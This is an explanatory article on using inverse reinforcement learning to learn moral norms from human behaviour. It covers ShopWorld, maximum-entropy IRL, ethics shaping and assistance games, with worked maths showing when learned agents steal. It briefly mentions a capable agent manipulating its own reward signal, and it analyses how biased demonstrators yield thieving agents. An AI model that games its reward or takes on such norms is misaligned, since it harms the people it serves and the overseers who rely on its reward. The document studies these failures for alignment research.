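# Learning moral norms from human behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning, and how such systems can be misused

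## What inverse reinforcement learning is and why it was proposed for ethics

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. The input is a record of behaviour, such as the tracks of cars joining a motorway. The output is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. The method looks for numbers that make the recorded behaviour a good way to earn a high total. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented three algorithms that could be used to teach a machine a skill by letting it watch someone who has it, or to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

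In 2015, Russell and two co-authors added ethics to that list by suggesting that a machine might learn human values in the same way, by observing people. The suggestion interested researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how autonomous systems can be made to behave ethically. Until then, they had mostly written the rules themselves.

### ShopWorld and the Markov decision process

Nearly all of this work describes behaviour as a Markov decision process (MDP). One example is ShopWorld, a simulated shop introduced in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017). An agent (a program that chooses actions) stands in the shop with 50 dollars. A trinket on the shelf costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. The agent can pick the trinket up, put it down, buy it or leave the shop.

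| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each time step the agent stays in the shop | −0.1 |
| Leaving with the trinket, paid for or not | +60 |
| Having bought the trinket (counted on leaving) | −30 |
| The shop catching the agent as it steals | −100 |

In ShopWorld, the agent steals by leaving with a trinket it has not paid for. There is no separate action named "steal". Arnold and colleagues offer the dollar figures as examples and specify only that the chance of capture is small.

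*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines an MDP as having five parts. The *states* are the situations the agent can be in. In ShopWorld, a state records whether the trinket is on the shelf, whether the agent is holding it, whether the agent has bought it and whether the agent is still in the shop. The *actions* are the four moves above. The *transitions* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Most transitions in ShopWorld are certain, but leaving with an unpaid trinket only sometimes leads to capture. The *reward function* gives the numbers in the table. The *discount*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one.

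"Markov" means that what happens next can depend on the present state and action, but not on how the agent got there. Anything from the past that matters must therefore be part of the state, which is why the ShopWorld state includes whether the agent has already paid.

The agent tries to make the discounted total large:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the next, and so on. Take an agent that picks up the trinket, buys it and walks out. It loses 0.1 on each of two steps in the shop and gains 60 − 30 = 30 on leaving. With no discounting (γ = 1) the total is 29.8. With γ = 0.9 it is −0.1 − 0.09 + 0.81 × 30, or 24.11, because the gain comes two steps late.

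A *policy* specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Its value is the total reward the agent earns on average by following it, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

### From reward to behaviour, and back

The ordinary, forward problem starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. Reinforcement learning solves it by trial and error. In Q-learning, one of the oldest methods and still a standard one, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the rule for revising that estimate after every step:

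Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is its new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The term in brackets is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the agent expected. The learning rate, α, sets how much of that difference the agent corrects at once. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one in case it finds something better. If it keeps trying every action in every state, the estimates converge to the right values.

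All this assumes that somebody has supplied the reward, which is often the hard part. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging into heavy traffic. A designer might award +1 whenever the merging car's speed gets closer to that of the car beside it and −1 whenever the speeds move further apart. This reward leaves out the distances to the cars in front and behind, and adding them means more tuning of the reward values against one another.

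In Arora and Doshi's definition of IRL, the learner is given an MDP without its reward function and a set of demonstrations, each a recorded sequence of states and actions, and must find the reward function that best explains them. The demonstrator (Arora and Doshi say "expert") is the person or machine whose behaviour is recorded, and is usually assumed to follow an optimal policy for some reward the learner cannot see. The classical version also assumes that the learner knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, and that the record contains no errors. Many rewards can explain the same record, so IRL methods need some further principle for choosing among them. The methods also differ in how they search for the reward.

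To keep the search manageable, most methods describe a situation by its *features*, measurable properties on which the reward may depend, and suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Each φ (phi) is a feature and each w is its weight. ShopWorld's reward already has this form. Its features are "left with the trinket", "bought it", "caught stealing" and "still in the shop", with weights 60, −30, −100 and −0.1. An IRL system watching a shopper would be given the features and would have to recover the four weights. It could not give a weight to a feature missing from the list. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) also assumes that the features are known. It uses driving as an example of a task that people can readily demonstrate but whose reward is hard to write down. The application that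 drew most attention to the field was helicopter flight. Researchers inferred a skilled pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train a helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

Roboticists also train systems to copy a demonstrator directly. In this method, called behaviour cloning, the system learns which action went with which state and does not infer a reward. Kasenberg (2017), in *AI Ethics*, gives two reasons for inferring the reward instead. The demonstrations will not cover every situation, and a system that only copies has no guidance in the ones they miss. The learner may also have a different body, as when a robot on wheels watches a person on legs, and so be unable to take the same actions. Arora and Doshi, crediting Russell, add that a slight change in the environment, say in how reliably actions have their intended effect, can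 make a learned policy useless. The reward still ranks the outcomes, so the agent can use it to work out a new policy. However, Kasenberg points out that a reward function is tied to the states over which it was learned and is hard to transfer to a setting whose states record quite different facts.

A reward can also come from people's choices, without any demonstration of the task. The researcher shows someone two options, A and B, which may be two recorded sequences of behaviour, and asks which is better. People are not perfectly consistent, so the method treats the answer as partly random and supposes that the better option wins more often the further ahead it is. The usual formula goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

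P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [ exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) ]

R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two options, and exp is the exponential function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Given many such answers, the learner looks for the reward function that makes them most probable. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence.

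### Rewards, constraints and norms

A reward function puts everything on one scale. If being caught lowers the reward by 100, an agent that maximises total reward will accept being caught in exchange for a gain of more than 100 elsewhere. This describes much behaviour well. Drivers, for example, give up a little comfort to save a little time.

A constraint is a formal limit on states or actions that the agent may not cross, whatever the reward. Arnold and colleagues illustrate it with a grid of nine squares, two of which are goals. The upper-left goal is easier to reach and may offer a higher reward, but the designer has forbidden it. An ordinary learning agent would go to the upper-left goal, but with the constraint it learns the route to the upper-right goal instead. Raising the reward for the forbidden square would make no difference, because the agent maximises reward only within what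 the constraint allows.

A norm is a standard, shared within a society, that obliges, permits or forbids something in given circumstances. An engineer can represent a norm as a penalty in the reward or as a constraint, and the choice affects how far the norm can give way to other goals. Neither representation alone specifies when the norm applies or what its exceptions are.

Logicians have a notation for this, deontic logic, which Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, sets out for use with reinforcement learning. O(p) means that p is obligatory, P(p) that it is permitted and F(p) that it is forbidden. Each form can stand in for the others with the help of "not":

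- F(p) is the same as O(not p)
- P(p) is the same as not O(not p)
- O(p) is the same as not P(not p)

So "it is forbidden to leave with an unpaid trinket" means the same as "it is obligatory not to leave with an unpaid trinket", and implies that doing so is not permitted. Most norms have a condition, which is written after a bar. For example, F(leave | holding and not paid) forbids leaving only when the agent is holding something it has not paid for. Arnold and colleagues use much the same form, a condition followed by an obligation, permission or prohibition that applies to an action or a state of affairs. Exceptions are written as further norms. For example, there may be an obligation to do p and a permission not to do p when q is true. On the reading Alcaraz adopts, the permission overrides the obligation whenever q is true.

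A shop camera can record someone leaving with an item without paying, but a rule is needed to classify that as theft. Philosophers call such rules constitutive norms, and they have the form "X counts as Y". In Alcaraz's example, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing unless the person is the manager. A program that applies norms therefore needs a labelling function, which determines which facts, such as "paid", hold in the current state. In ShopWorld, the state description already includes those facts.

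### The proposal

The case for using IRL in ethics begins with the difficulty of specifying what a machine should do. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which *AI Magazine* had printed in 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) take an example from the standard textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will dump the dirt, clean it up and dump it again. It should have been told to keep the floor clean. That mistake is easy to fix, but for a powerful system acting across many areas of life, Russell and colleagues think that stating human preferences explicitly "may not be practical". They ask the reader to imagine a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, that captures an entire body of law. Even a literal rendering of the law was far beyond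 the technology of the time. It would also have worked badly, because lawmakers expect people to apply laws flexibly, case by case, and to already have background values that a machine may lack.

They also doubted that ordinary reinforcement learning would be safe, because a sufficiently capable agent might learn to manipulate its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They wanted research on systems that acquire values while running, and gave IRL as an example. They write that it "may offer a viable approach", in which the machine would observe someone who behaves rationally, or nearly so, and infer that person's preferences.

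The whole original proposal is that one hedged sentence among the long-term priorities. In the next sentence, Russell and colleagues mention alternatives, including methods that make other assumptions about how the observed person thinks and methods modelled on how humans acquire ethical values. They speak of "aligning" a machine's values with ours, and Arnold and colleagues discuss the idea under the label "value alignment". The article was the basis for an open letter that gathered more than 8,000 signatures, an unusual reach for a list of research topics.

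Kasenberg, who has also criticised IRL, sees a practical attraction in it: nobody has to write out every small convention or repeatedly tune a reward, because a robot can watch people going about their lives and improve its estimate with each observation. Examples of behaviour are also easier to find than complete instructions. Arora and Doshi note that hardly anyone can supply a driver's full policy, the right action for every situation, while data sets of real driving already exist. Arnold and colleagues describe the hope that IRL would adapt better than rules written in logic and be more reliable than reinforcement learning with a hand-made reward, but they doubt that observed behaviour is enough for ethics.

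Few people who have tried to specify a reward by hand would dispute that the result is incomplete. The claim that behaviour can supply what is missing is weaker, because it requires more in ethics than it did in the early applications. A helicopter pilot's flying is very nearly the standard of good flying. In ethics, the demonstrators must be acting, more or less successfully, on a reward that includes their moral concerns, and Kasenberg readily grants that people do not always do what is right.

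Researchers have taken up the idea on a modest scale. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed work that appeared before January 2024. They listed seven papers under IRL and its variants, thirteen under multi-objective reinforcement learning, where ethics is a separate goal alongside the main task, and three under constrained or safe reinforcement learning. Some of the seven are only loosely related to morality. In one, an agent plays Tetris while considering people's preferences about where the colours go. In another, a robot chef learns to cook meals its owner will like. Vishwanath and colleagues remark that such examples seem to be more about learning preferences than about anything with ethical force.

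## Choosing whose behaviour to learn from

The operator of an IRL system (whoever trains, configures or deploys it) has to decide which people to observe, and in which situations, before the system can infer anything. In ShopWorld, that decision largely determines whether the resulting agent pays or steals.

### When theft pays in ShopWorld

Let p be the probability that the shop catches an agent leaving with an unpaid trinket. Ignoring the small charge for time, buying returns 60 − 30 = 30. Stealing returns 60, less 100 whenever the shop catches the agent, which averages 60 − 100p. Theft pays better when

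60 − 100p > 30, that is, when p < 0.3

The trinket's value cancels out, so stealing beats buying whenever the expected penalty, 100p, is below the price. Including the charge for time moves the threshold for p only to 0.301, because buying takes one extra step. If the shop catches one thief in twenty, stealing returns 55. If the price rises above 60, buying loses money, and stealing beats leaving empty-handed for any p below 0.6.

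Arnold and colleagues expect an ordinary reinforcement learner to discover this quickly, and a system that applies IRL to such agents to learn to shoplift too. They did not run the experiment, but the reasoning is hard to fault. If the system recovered all four weights exactly, it would learn a penalty of 30 for paying and 100 for being caught, but no weight for dishonesty, because the thieves had none. It would therefore pay in a shop with good security and steal in an unguarded one.

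The operator might delete every recording that ends in capture. At p = 0.05, this removes about five thefts in a hundred, and the recordings of the rest no longer show that stealing carries any risk. To remove those as well, the operator needs a rule for recognising theft and its exceptions, such as the manager who may take an item home, but that rule is much of what the system was supposed to learn.

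### From what people do to what they ought to do

Philosophers call the general difficulty the is-ought gap. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a critique of attempts to align machines by giving them fixed values, traces it to David Hume, who observed in 1739 that factual premises alone cannot entail a conclusion about what ought to be done. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) develop this point into an objection to IRL in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish "mimetic" alignment, which imitates what people do or say they value, from "anchored" alignment, which ties the machine to values that matter for their own sake. A mimetic machine is as honest as the average person, while an anchored one is honest apart from familiar exceptions, such as lying to a gunman who asks where your spouse is.

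Their argument starts from the inference that because few people tell the truth, not telling the truth is ethical. The inference is invalid whether or not its conclusion is true, because the premise contains nothing about right or wrong. A normative conclusion follows only if at least one premise is normative. Demonstrations record only what people did, so a record of whether shoppers paid cannot show whether payment is obligatory, however long the record is.

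Adding a premise such as "machines ought to have our values" makes the inference from how people behave to how machines ought to behave valid. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) grant this but reject the premise. Research finds that most people cheat a little, and people do not want for themselves all the values they observe in others. Kim and colleagues add that whole societies have practised and condoned slavery. Trainers can keep a machine away from behaviour they consider unethical, but then its norms come from the trainers' principles. Kim and colleagues consider this reasonable, provided the trainers state and justify those principles.

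The logic is sound, but it is about what justifies a norm. Behaviour can be good evidence of a norm without justifying it, just as a good doctor's habits are evidence of which treatments work but do not make them work. Kim and colleagues come close to saying this. They accept that parents successfully teach children by rewarding behaviour the parents already think right, and they describe their subject as the justification of ethics rather than its teaching. Someone who wants a robot that pays in shops can accept the whole argument and still use IRL, as long as someone has first judged that these shoppers are worth learning from.

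Some norms grow out of practice. Russell, writing for the website Edge, mentions customary international law, which rests on observing what states customarily do out of a sense of obligation. This example supports IRL less than it might seem to, because an observer must first distinguish what states do out of obligation from what they do for convenience. Custom also arguably binds states only because they already accept that it should.

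The alternative that Kim and colleagues propose uses observation to establish facts, not norms. In their example, also a shop theft, someone takes a watch from an open display because they want it and can get away with it. If those reasons justify the act for one person, they justify it for everyone who has them. But if everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install security and the thefts would fail, so the thief's plan is inconsistent with everyone adopting it. In ShopWorld's terms, the plan needs a low p, and widespread theft would raise p. Observation helps only with the factual question of whether thieves would still get away with it if everyone stole, for instance through a poll. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, briefly explain why they find such principles reasonable but do not attempt a full defence. An operator who adopts these principles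 is also making a moral choice.

### Choosing exemplary people

An operator who accepts that someone must judge the demonstrators can try to find good ones. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) suggests that a machine could learn to behave well by imitating a moral expert, if such people exist and others can identify them. Virtue ethicists, who start from good character instead of rules or consequences, have long had to face both questions.

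Sometimes designers can get good behaviour from a system just by choosing the right place to train it. Johnson and Kuipers built a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Kim and colleagues remark that the same wheelchair might have become a "demon wheelchair" if it had been trained among the jostling crowds of a New York street. The learning method would have been the same, so the good result depended on the researchers' choice of pedestrians, which Kim and colleagues count as an application of ethical principles.

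For harder questions, professional ethicists are the natural candidates. Anderson and Anderson used ethicists' judgements of particular cases, rather than their conduct, to train a program that extracts a general principle. Kim and colleagues consider this one of the better attempts but raise two difficulties. First, experts disagree, and experiments have found that irrelevant factors sway their intuitions about as much as anyone else's. Second, the operator needs an independent standard of rightness to check that the experts are usually right, and Kim and colleagues argue that the operator may as well use that standard from the start.

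People can often recognise good conduct in a particular case without being able to write a rule for every case, which is much of the reason for trying IRL. An operator's judgement of a few hundred recordings may therefore be more useful than any rule they could write. But that judgement may be biased in ways the operator cannot detect. Kim and colleagues describe research on "bounded ethicality", in which people act against their own moral beliefs without noticing. For example, they favour their own group or overlook misconduct when noticing it would be inconvenient. Looking for "unbiased" demonstrators does not solve this, because whoever chooses them is subject to the same tendencies.

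### Trusting the majority

In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) assume that most people behave ethically under normal circumstances, so they don't need to search for exemplary people. They propose recording people with different aims, such as jogging, walking or wandering about, because whatever the recordings have in common is then more likely to reflect a shared ethical code. The agent still learns its task from an ordinary reward, and the recordings only adjust that reward. Wu and Lin call this ethics shaping and present it as a less demanding alternative to IRL.

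The method first turns the recordings into a "human policy", which estimates how likely each action is to be the best one in each state. It then compares this with the agent's current policy and changes the reward in two cases:

- If the agent is more likely than people to take an action that people almost never take, it receives a penalty.
- If the agent is less likely than people to take an action that people very probably would take, it receives a bonus.

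The size of the adjustment grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Wu and Lin tried this in three simulations. In the first, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid to fetch milk. It receives 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step. The room contains sixteen babies, five of them crying, but the reward does not depend on them. With ethics shaping, the robot walked into fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones. It also comforted more than the simulated humans did. In the second, a car in traffic hit far fewer injured cats, with no significant change in collisions. In the third, a car picked up many more elderly people with dementia stranded in traffic, but did slightly worse at its driving task.

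Wu and Lin simulated all of the "human" data by combining random movement with ethical rules. With probability 0.95, the simulated humans avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones next to them. The experiments therefore show that ethics shaping can pass on good behaviour when the majority behaves well, but they do not test whether the majority does. In the driving data, the simulated drivers put avoiding harm to cats ahead of avoiding collisions, a moral ranking that few motorists would accept.

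The method is also hard on minorities. Under Wu and Lin's formula, the odds that action a is the best one, as against action b, are

[ C / (1 − C) ]ⁿ

where n is the number of times people chose a minus the number of times they chose b, and C is the confidence placed in each choice. Wu and Lin set C to 0.95, so every extra choice multiplies the odds by 19. If three people turn left and one turns right, the odds in favour of left are already 361 to 1. The formula assumes that each state has only one best action. Where two customs are equally acceptable, the less common one all but disappears from the human policy, and an agent that follows it may incur a penalty. In a ShopWorld where thieves outnumber paying customers by even a few, the agent could incur a penalty for paying.

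Using majority data partly answers the objection from cheating. If each person cheats only now and then, honest choices outnumber dishonest ones in most situations, and ethics shaping would discourage cheating. But it would encourage a wrong that most of a society commits. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* that observation may align a machine with human habits but does not guarantee ethical behaviour. They consider observation inadequate for norms that allow no exceptions, such as the rule that a robot sent to buy something must never steal it.

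### Serving people instead of copying them

Russell (2017) argues in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, that a machine can learn from bad behaviour without adopting it. The talk gives the example of an official who takes bribes to feed a family and send the children to school. Russell argues that a machine that understands this need not start stealing, because it has no objective of its own and is there to help people get what they want.

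Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) develops the idea, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates its three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell and others formalise this as an assistance game, in which a robot must maximise a reward that the human knows and it does not. The robot begins with a probability for each reward the human might have and revises these as the two interact. A robot that watches someone eat breakfast would learn to make breakfast rather than to eat it. Because the robot remains uncertain about the reward, it has reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell counts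 everything people have written or filmed as behaviour, and even a refusal to answer a question.

In ShopWorld, this still leaves open whom the robot serves. A robot that serves only the thief might well steal for the thief. Russell intends everyone's preferences to count, including the shopkeeper's, and one way to do this is to add them up. Suppose that the trinket cost the shopkeeper k dollars and that dollars measure both people's preferences.

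| | Shopper | Shopkeeper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 30 | 30 − k | 60 − k |
| Theft | 60 − 100p | −k | 60 − k − 100p |

The two totals differ by 100p, the expected punishment. If the thief is certain to escape, the totals are equal, because theft only moves 30 dollars from one person to the other. To judge the theft itself wrong, the robot would have to count something else, such as other people's wish to live in a place where customers pay.

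*The Specification Trap* objects that assistance games only relocate the is-ought gap, since they assume that the human has a utility function and then estimate it. This is true, but Russell does not try to derive the "ought" from behaviour. He states it openly in his first principle, where critics can dispute it. Kim and colleagues point out that "values" can mean either what people find desirable or what is ethically right. Russell chooses the first meaning. In a passage of *Human Compatible* that Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell denies wanting to install any single value system or to give machines moral values for resolving dilemmas, and he prefers the word "preferences" for that reason. This answers much of the is-ought objection, but it also gives up the aim of learning ethics from behaviour, because people's moral views then influence the machine only as preferences,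 alongside their preferences about everyday things such as food.

### One group, several groups or a mixture

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists as open problems how to combine different people's preferences, what to do about evil preferences, and how to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. Operators who train systems on human behaviour face the same problems as soon as their demonstrators disagree.

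| Whose behaviour | Effect on minorities | Effect on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One group | Outsiders' norms are missing | Little is visible, so the system may seem more certain than it should |
| Everyone, pooled | Small groups have little influence | Conflicting norms blur into an average or a majority view |
| A separate model for each group | Each group keeps its own norms, if it has enough data | It returns when an action affects two groups |
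| A weighted mixture | It depends on the weights | The operator settles it by choosing the weights |

Learning from one group is the simplest option, and may suit a robot that never leaves that group. It becomes dangerous when the group is hostile to others. An essay published by Brown University (2015) warns that people are mostly kind to those they see as part of their group and can be ruthless towards everyone else, so a robot that learned this pattern would threaten anyone it classed as an outsider. A narrow sample also makes local norms look universal. Slate's *Why You Can't Teach Human Values to Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites research by the psychologists Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, who found that broad claims about human psychology based on experiments in rich Western societies do not generalise beyond those societies.

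Pooling judgments from more people also brings in their prejudices. The Moral Machine, a website run by the MIT Media Lab, has collected over 30 million answers from more than 180 countries about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. Researchers used the answers to estimate how much each respondent values, say, a young person's life relative to an old person's, and combined these estimates into one for each region. Kim and colleagues consider a region that places less value on an ethnic minority, where the bias would pass into the cars. The designers could leave ethnicity out of the questions, but that would also be an ethical choice, and the result would no longer describe the culture accurately.

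Keeping separate models avoids the averaging, and researchers have trained agents separately on the behaviour of two cultural groups. Russell thinks the approach could extend to billions of models, one for each person. In a reply that Gardels prints, Russell adds that a machine maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would follow Chinese preferences when an action affects only Chinese people and American preferences when it affects only Americans. An action that affects both needs a trade-off, whoever makes it. But Russell also says that a person's right to life overrides someone else's deeply held belief that the person must die. Maximising the sum does not guarantee this, because the sum would favour the person's death if enough people held the belief strongly enough. The limit therefore has to come from a moral judgement.

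The choice of weights can reverse a decision. Suppose a delivery robot could save time by crossing a burial ground. Eighty residents would each gain 1 unit from faster deliveries, and the other twenty, whose relatives are buried there, would each lose 3. The sum is 80 − 60 = 20, so the robot crosses, and a vote gives the same answer. If the operator gives the two groups equal weight, the average is (1 − 3) / 2 = −1, and the robot goes round. It also goes round under maximin, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which makes the worst-off as well off as possible. If each of the twenty lost 5, the sum would fall to −20, but the vote would still be eighty to twenty. The residents' behaviour does not determine which of these rules is right. According to Slate, Russell's advice is that machines should err towards doing nothing where values conflict. That seems sensible here, but doing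 nothing would not be neutral for a robot that could help an injured person.

Technical papers tend to leave the choice of whose behaviour to learn from to someone else. In *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) mention multi-objective IRL for cases where people contradict one another, but treat who should decide between their values as outside the paper's scope. Google DeepMind (2020) favours democratic methods such as voting and broad deliberation, which it thinks could give the chosen principles wide legitimacy. In *A Matter of Principle*, a talk written with a co-author, Keeling likewise argues for principles that come from fair processes and that people affected by a system could accept as justified.

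A fair process would be better than an operator choosing alone, but a vote does not by itself make a process fair. Kim and colleagues recall that in 1838 a constitutional convention in Pennsylvania voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the right to vote. Someone still has to decide who takes part, and in every system described here the researchers did. They chose which pedestrians the wheelchair would watch, and whether simulated drivers would prioritise avoiding cats over avoiding collisions. An operator with worse intentions could use the same freedom to pick bad demonstrators on purpose.

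## Inferring a reward function from what people do

Once the operator has chosen the demonstrators, the system has to turn their recorded behaviour into a reward function. This is difficult partly because people are inconsistent. If most shoppers pay and a few steal in the same situation, no reward function makes both choices the single best one. Every record also fits some useless rewards, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) deals with both difficulties by predicting how often people take each action, instead of assuming that they always take the best one. A reward of zero everywhere would then mean that people act at random, which most records contradict.

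*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a refined version of the method as the most popular form of IRL. Researchers still build on it. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to games with so many players that each one responds to the crowd as a whole.

### The maximum-entropy method

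Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms, here and below), and a choice that always goes the same way has an entropy of 0. The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for estimating probabilities from incomplete evidence. It selects the probabilities with the highest entropy among all those that fit the evidence, because any others would add an assumption the evidence does not support.

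In IRL, the evidence is a set of feature counts, which record how much of each feature an average demonstration contains. Many patterns of behaviour produce the same counts. Ziebart and colleagues select the most random of these patterns. Where every action has a certain outcome, this gives each path, meaning each possible sequence of states and actions, the probability

P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

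R(path) is the total reward along the path, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only two paths, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. However many paths there are, a path whose total reward is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

The learner still has to find the weights in the reward function. Gleave and Toyer set out the procedure:

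1. Count the features in the demonstrations and take the average.
2. Guess the weights. Zero will do.
3. Compute the "soft" policy for those weights, working backwards from the last time step:
   - Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average of V(s′) over the possible next states)
   - V(s) = log [ exp Q(s, a₁) + exp Q(s, a₂) + … ]
   - π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )
4. Work forwards from the starting state to find how often this policy would visit each state, and from that its own average feature counts.
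5. Update each weight: w ← w + α × (demonstrators' count − policy's count).
6. Return to step 3, and stop when the two sets of counts agree closely enough.

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and α is again a learning rate. At the last step there is no next state, so Q is just the reward. The formula for V replaces the maximum used in ordinary planning with a "soft" maximum. If two actions are worth 10 and 1, V is barely above 10. If both are worth 1, V is 1.69, because a second good option adds to the value of a state.

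That addition changes the predictions. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two places, where one route branches off at the first junction and the other two split later. The soft policy gives each route a probability of one third. A simpler model, which rates each turning by the best route beyond it, would give the first route a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, even though drivers have no reason to prefer the first.

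Step 5 raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrators produce more often than the policy does, and lowers the weight of any feature they produce less often. This is equivalent to searching for the weights that make the recorded behaviour most probable. Once the counts match, the policy scores as well as the demonstrators under their true reward, even if the learned weights differ from theirs. This holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. If shoppers also care about returning excess change and no feature records it, the policy can match every count and still keep the change.

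The method gives every action some probability, so it can also accommodate mistakes. Gleave and Toyer consider this important for modelling people, who often don't act optimally in complex tasks. The method assumes that mistakes are random, and rarer the more reward they lose. It therefore treats a shopper who planned a theft exactly like one who forgot to pay.

The word "causal" in the title of Gleave and Toyer's tutorial refers to how the method handles chance outcomes. The formula for P(path) is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 approximation multiplies exp(R) by the probability of the outcomes along the path. Gleave and Toyer show that this can make the modelled agent too willing to take risks. Suppose the shop in ShopWorld catches half of all thieves. Stealing then returns 60 or −40 with equal probability,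 an average of 10, while buying returns 30. The approximation gives stealing a value of log(½ exp(60) + ½ exp(−40)), about 59.3, and so predicts that nearly everyone will steal. The causal version counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. It averages over the outcomes before comparing actions, as in step 3, and so gives stealing a value of 10.

Ziebart and colleagues developed their method to learn how drivers choose routes. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and modelled the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 states. The 22 features described each road's type, speed and number of lanes, and the turns between roads. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations. On average, the predictions matched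 78.8 per cent of the distance driven, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that always picks the fastest route. The advantage is modest because taxi drivers mostly take fast routes. The task suited IRL because the features that matter to a driver were already in the road data.

### Ninety-eight buyers and two thieves

A simplified ShopWorld with a single decision shows what the method infers from imperfect shoppers. Of 100 shoppers holding the trinket, 98 pay before leaving and two steal it. The example uses two features, "bought" and "stole", and ignores capture and the time penalty. Everyone leaves with the trinket, so its value makes no difference.

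The demonstrators average 0.98 purchases and 0.02 thefts per visit. With both weights at zero, the soft policy buys half the time, so it makes 0.48 too few purchases and commits 0.48 too many thefts. If the learning rate is 1, the first update sets the weight of buying to 0.48 and the weight of stealing to −0.48. The weights now differ by 0.96, so the probability of buying rises to 1 / (1 + exp(−0.96)), or 0.72. Later updates are smaller because the policy's counts are closer to the demonstrators' counts.

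| Updates made | Reward gap (buying minus stealing) | Probability of buying | Remaining shortfall in purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.480 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.723 | 0.257 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 0.814 | 0.166 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 0.859 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 0.943 | 0.037 |
| Limit | 3.89 | 0.980 | 0 |

The weights stop changing when the policy buys 98 per cent of the time. At that point exp(gap) = 0.98 / 0.02 = 49, so the gap is ln 49, or about 3.9.

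This number is in units set by the randomness of the choices, not in dollars, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of buying by 2.7. An operator who adds the inferred reward to a task reward must therefore decide how the two scales compare. If the task reward gives more than 3.9 for leaving the shop quickly, and an agent that stops to pay would be too slow to earn it, an agent that maximises the sum of the two rewards will steal.

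How the agent uses the inferred reward matters as much as the reward itself. An agent that samples its actions from the fitted policy steals on 2 per cent of its visits, as the shoppers did. If such agents made 10,000 visits a day to a chain of shops, they would steal about 200 trinkets daily. An agent that maximises the reward never steals, because buying always scores higher.

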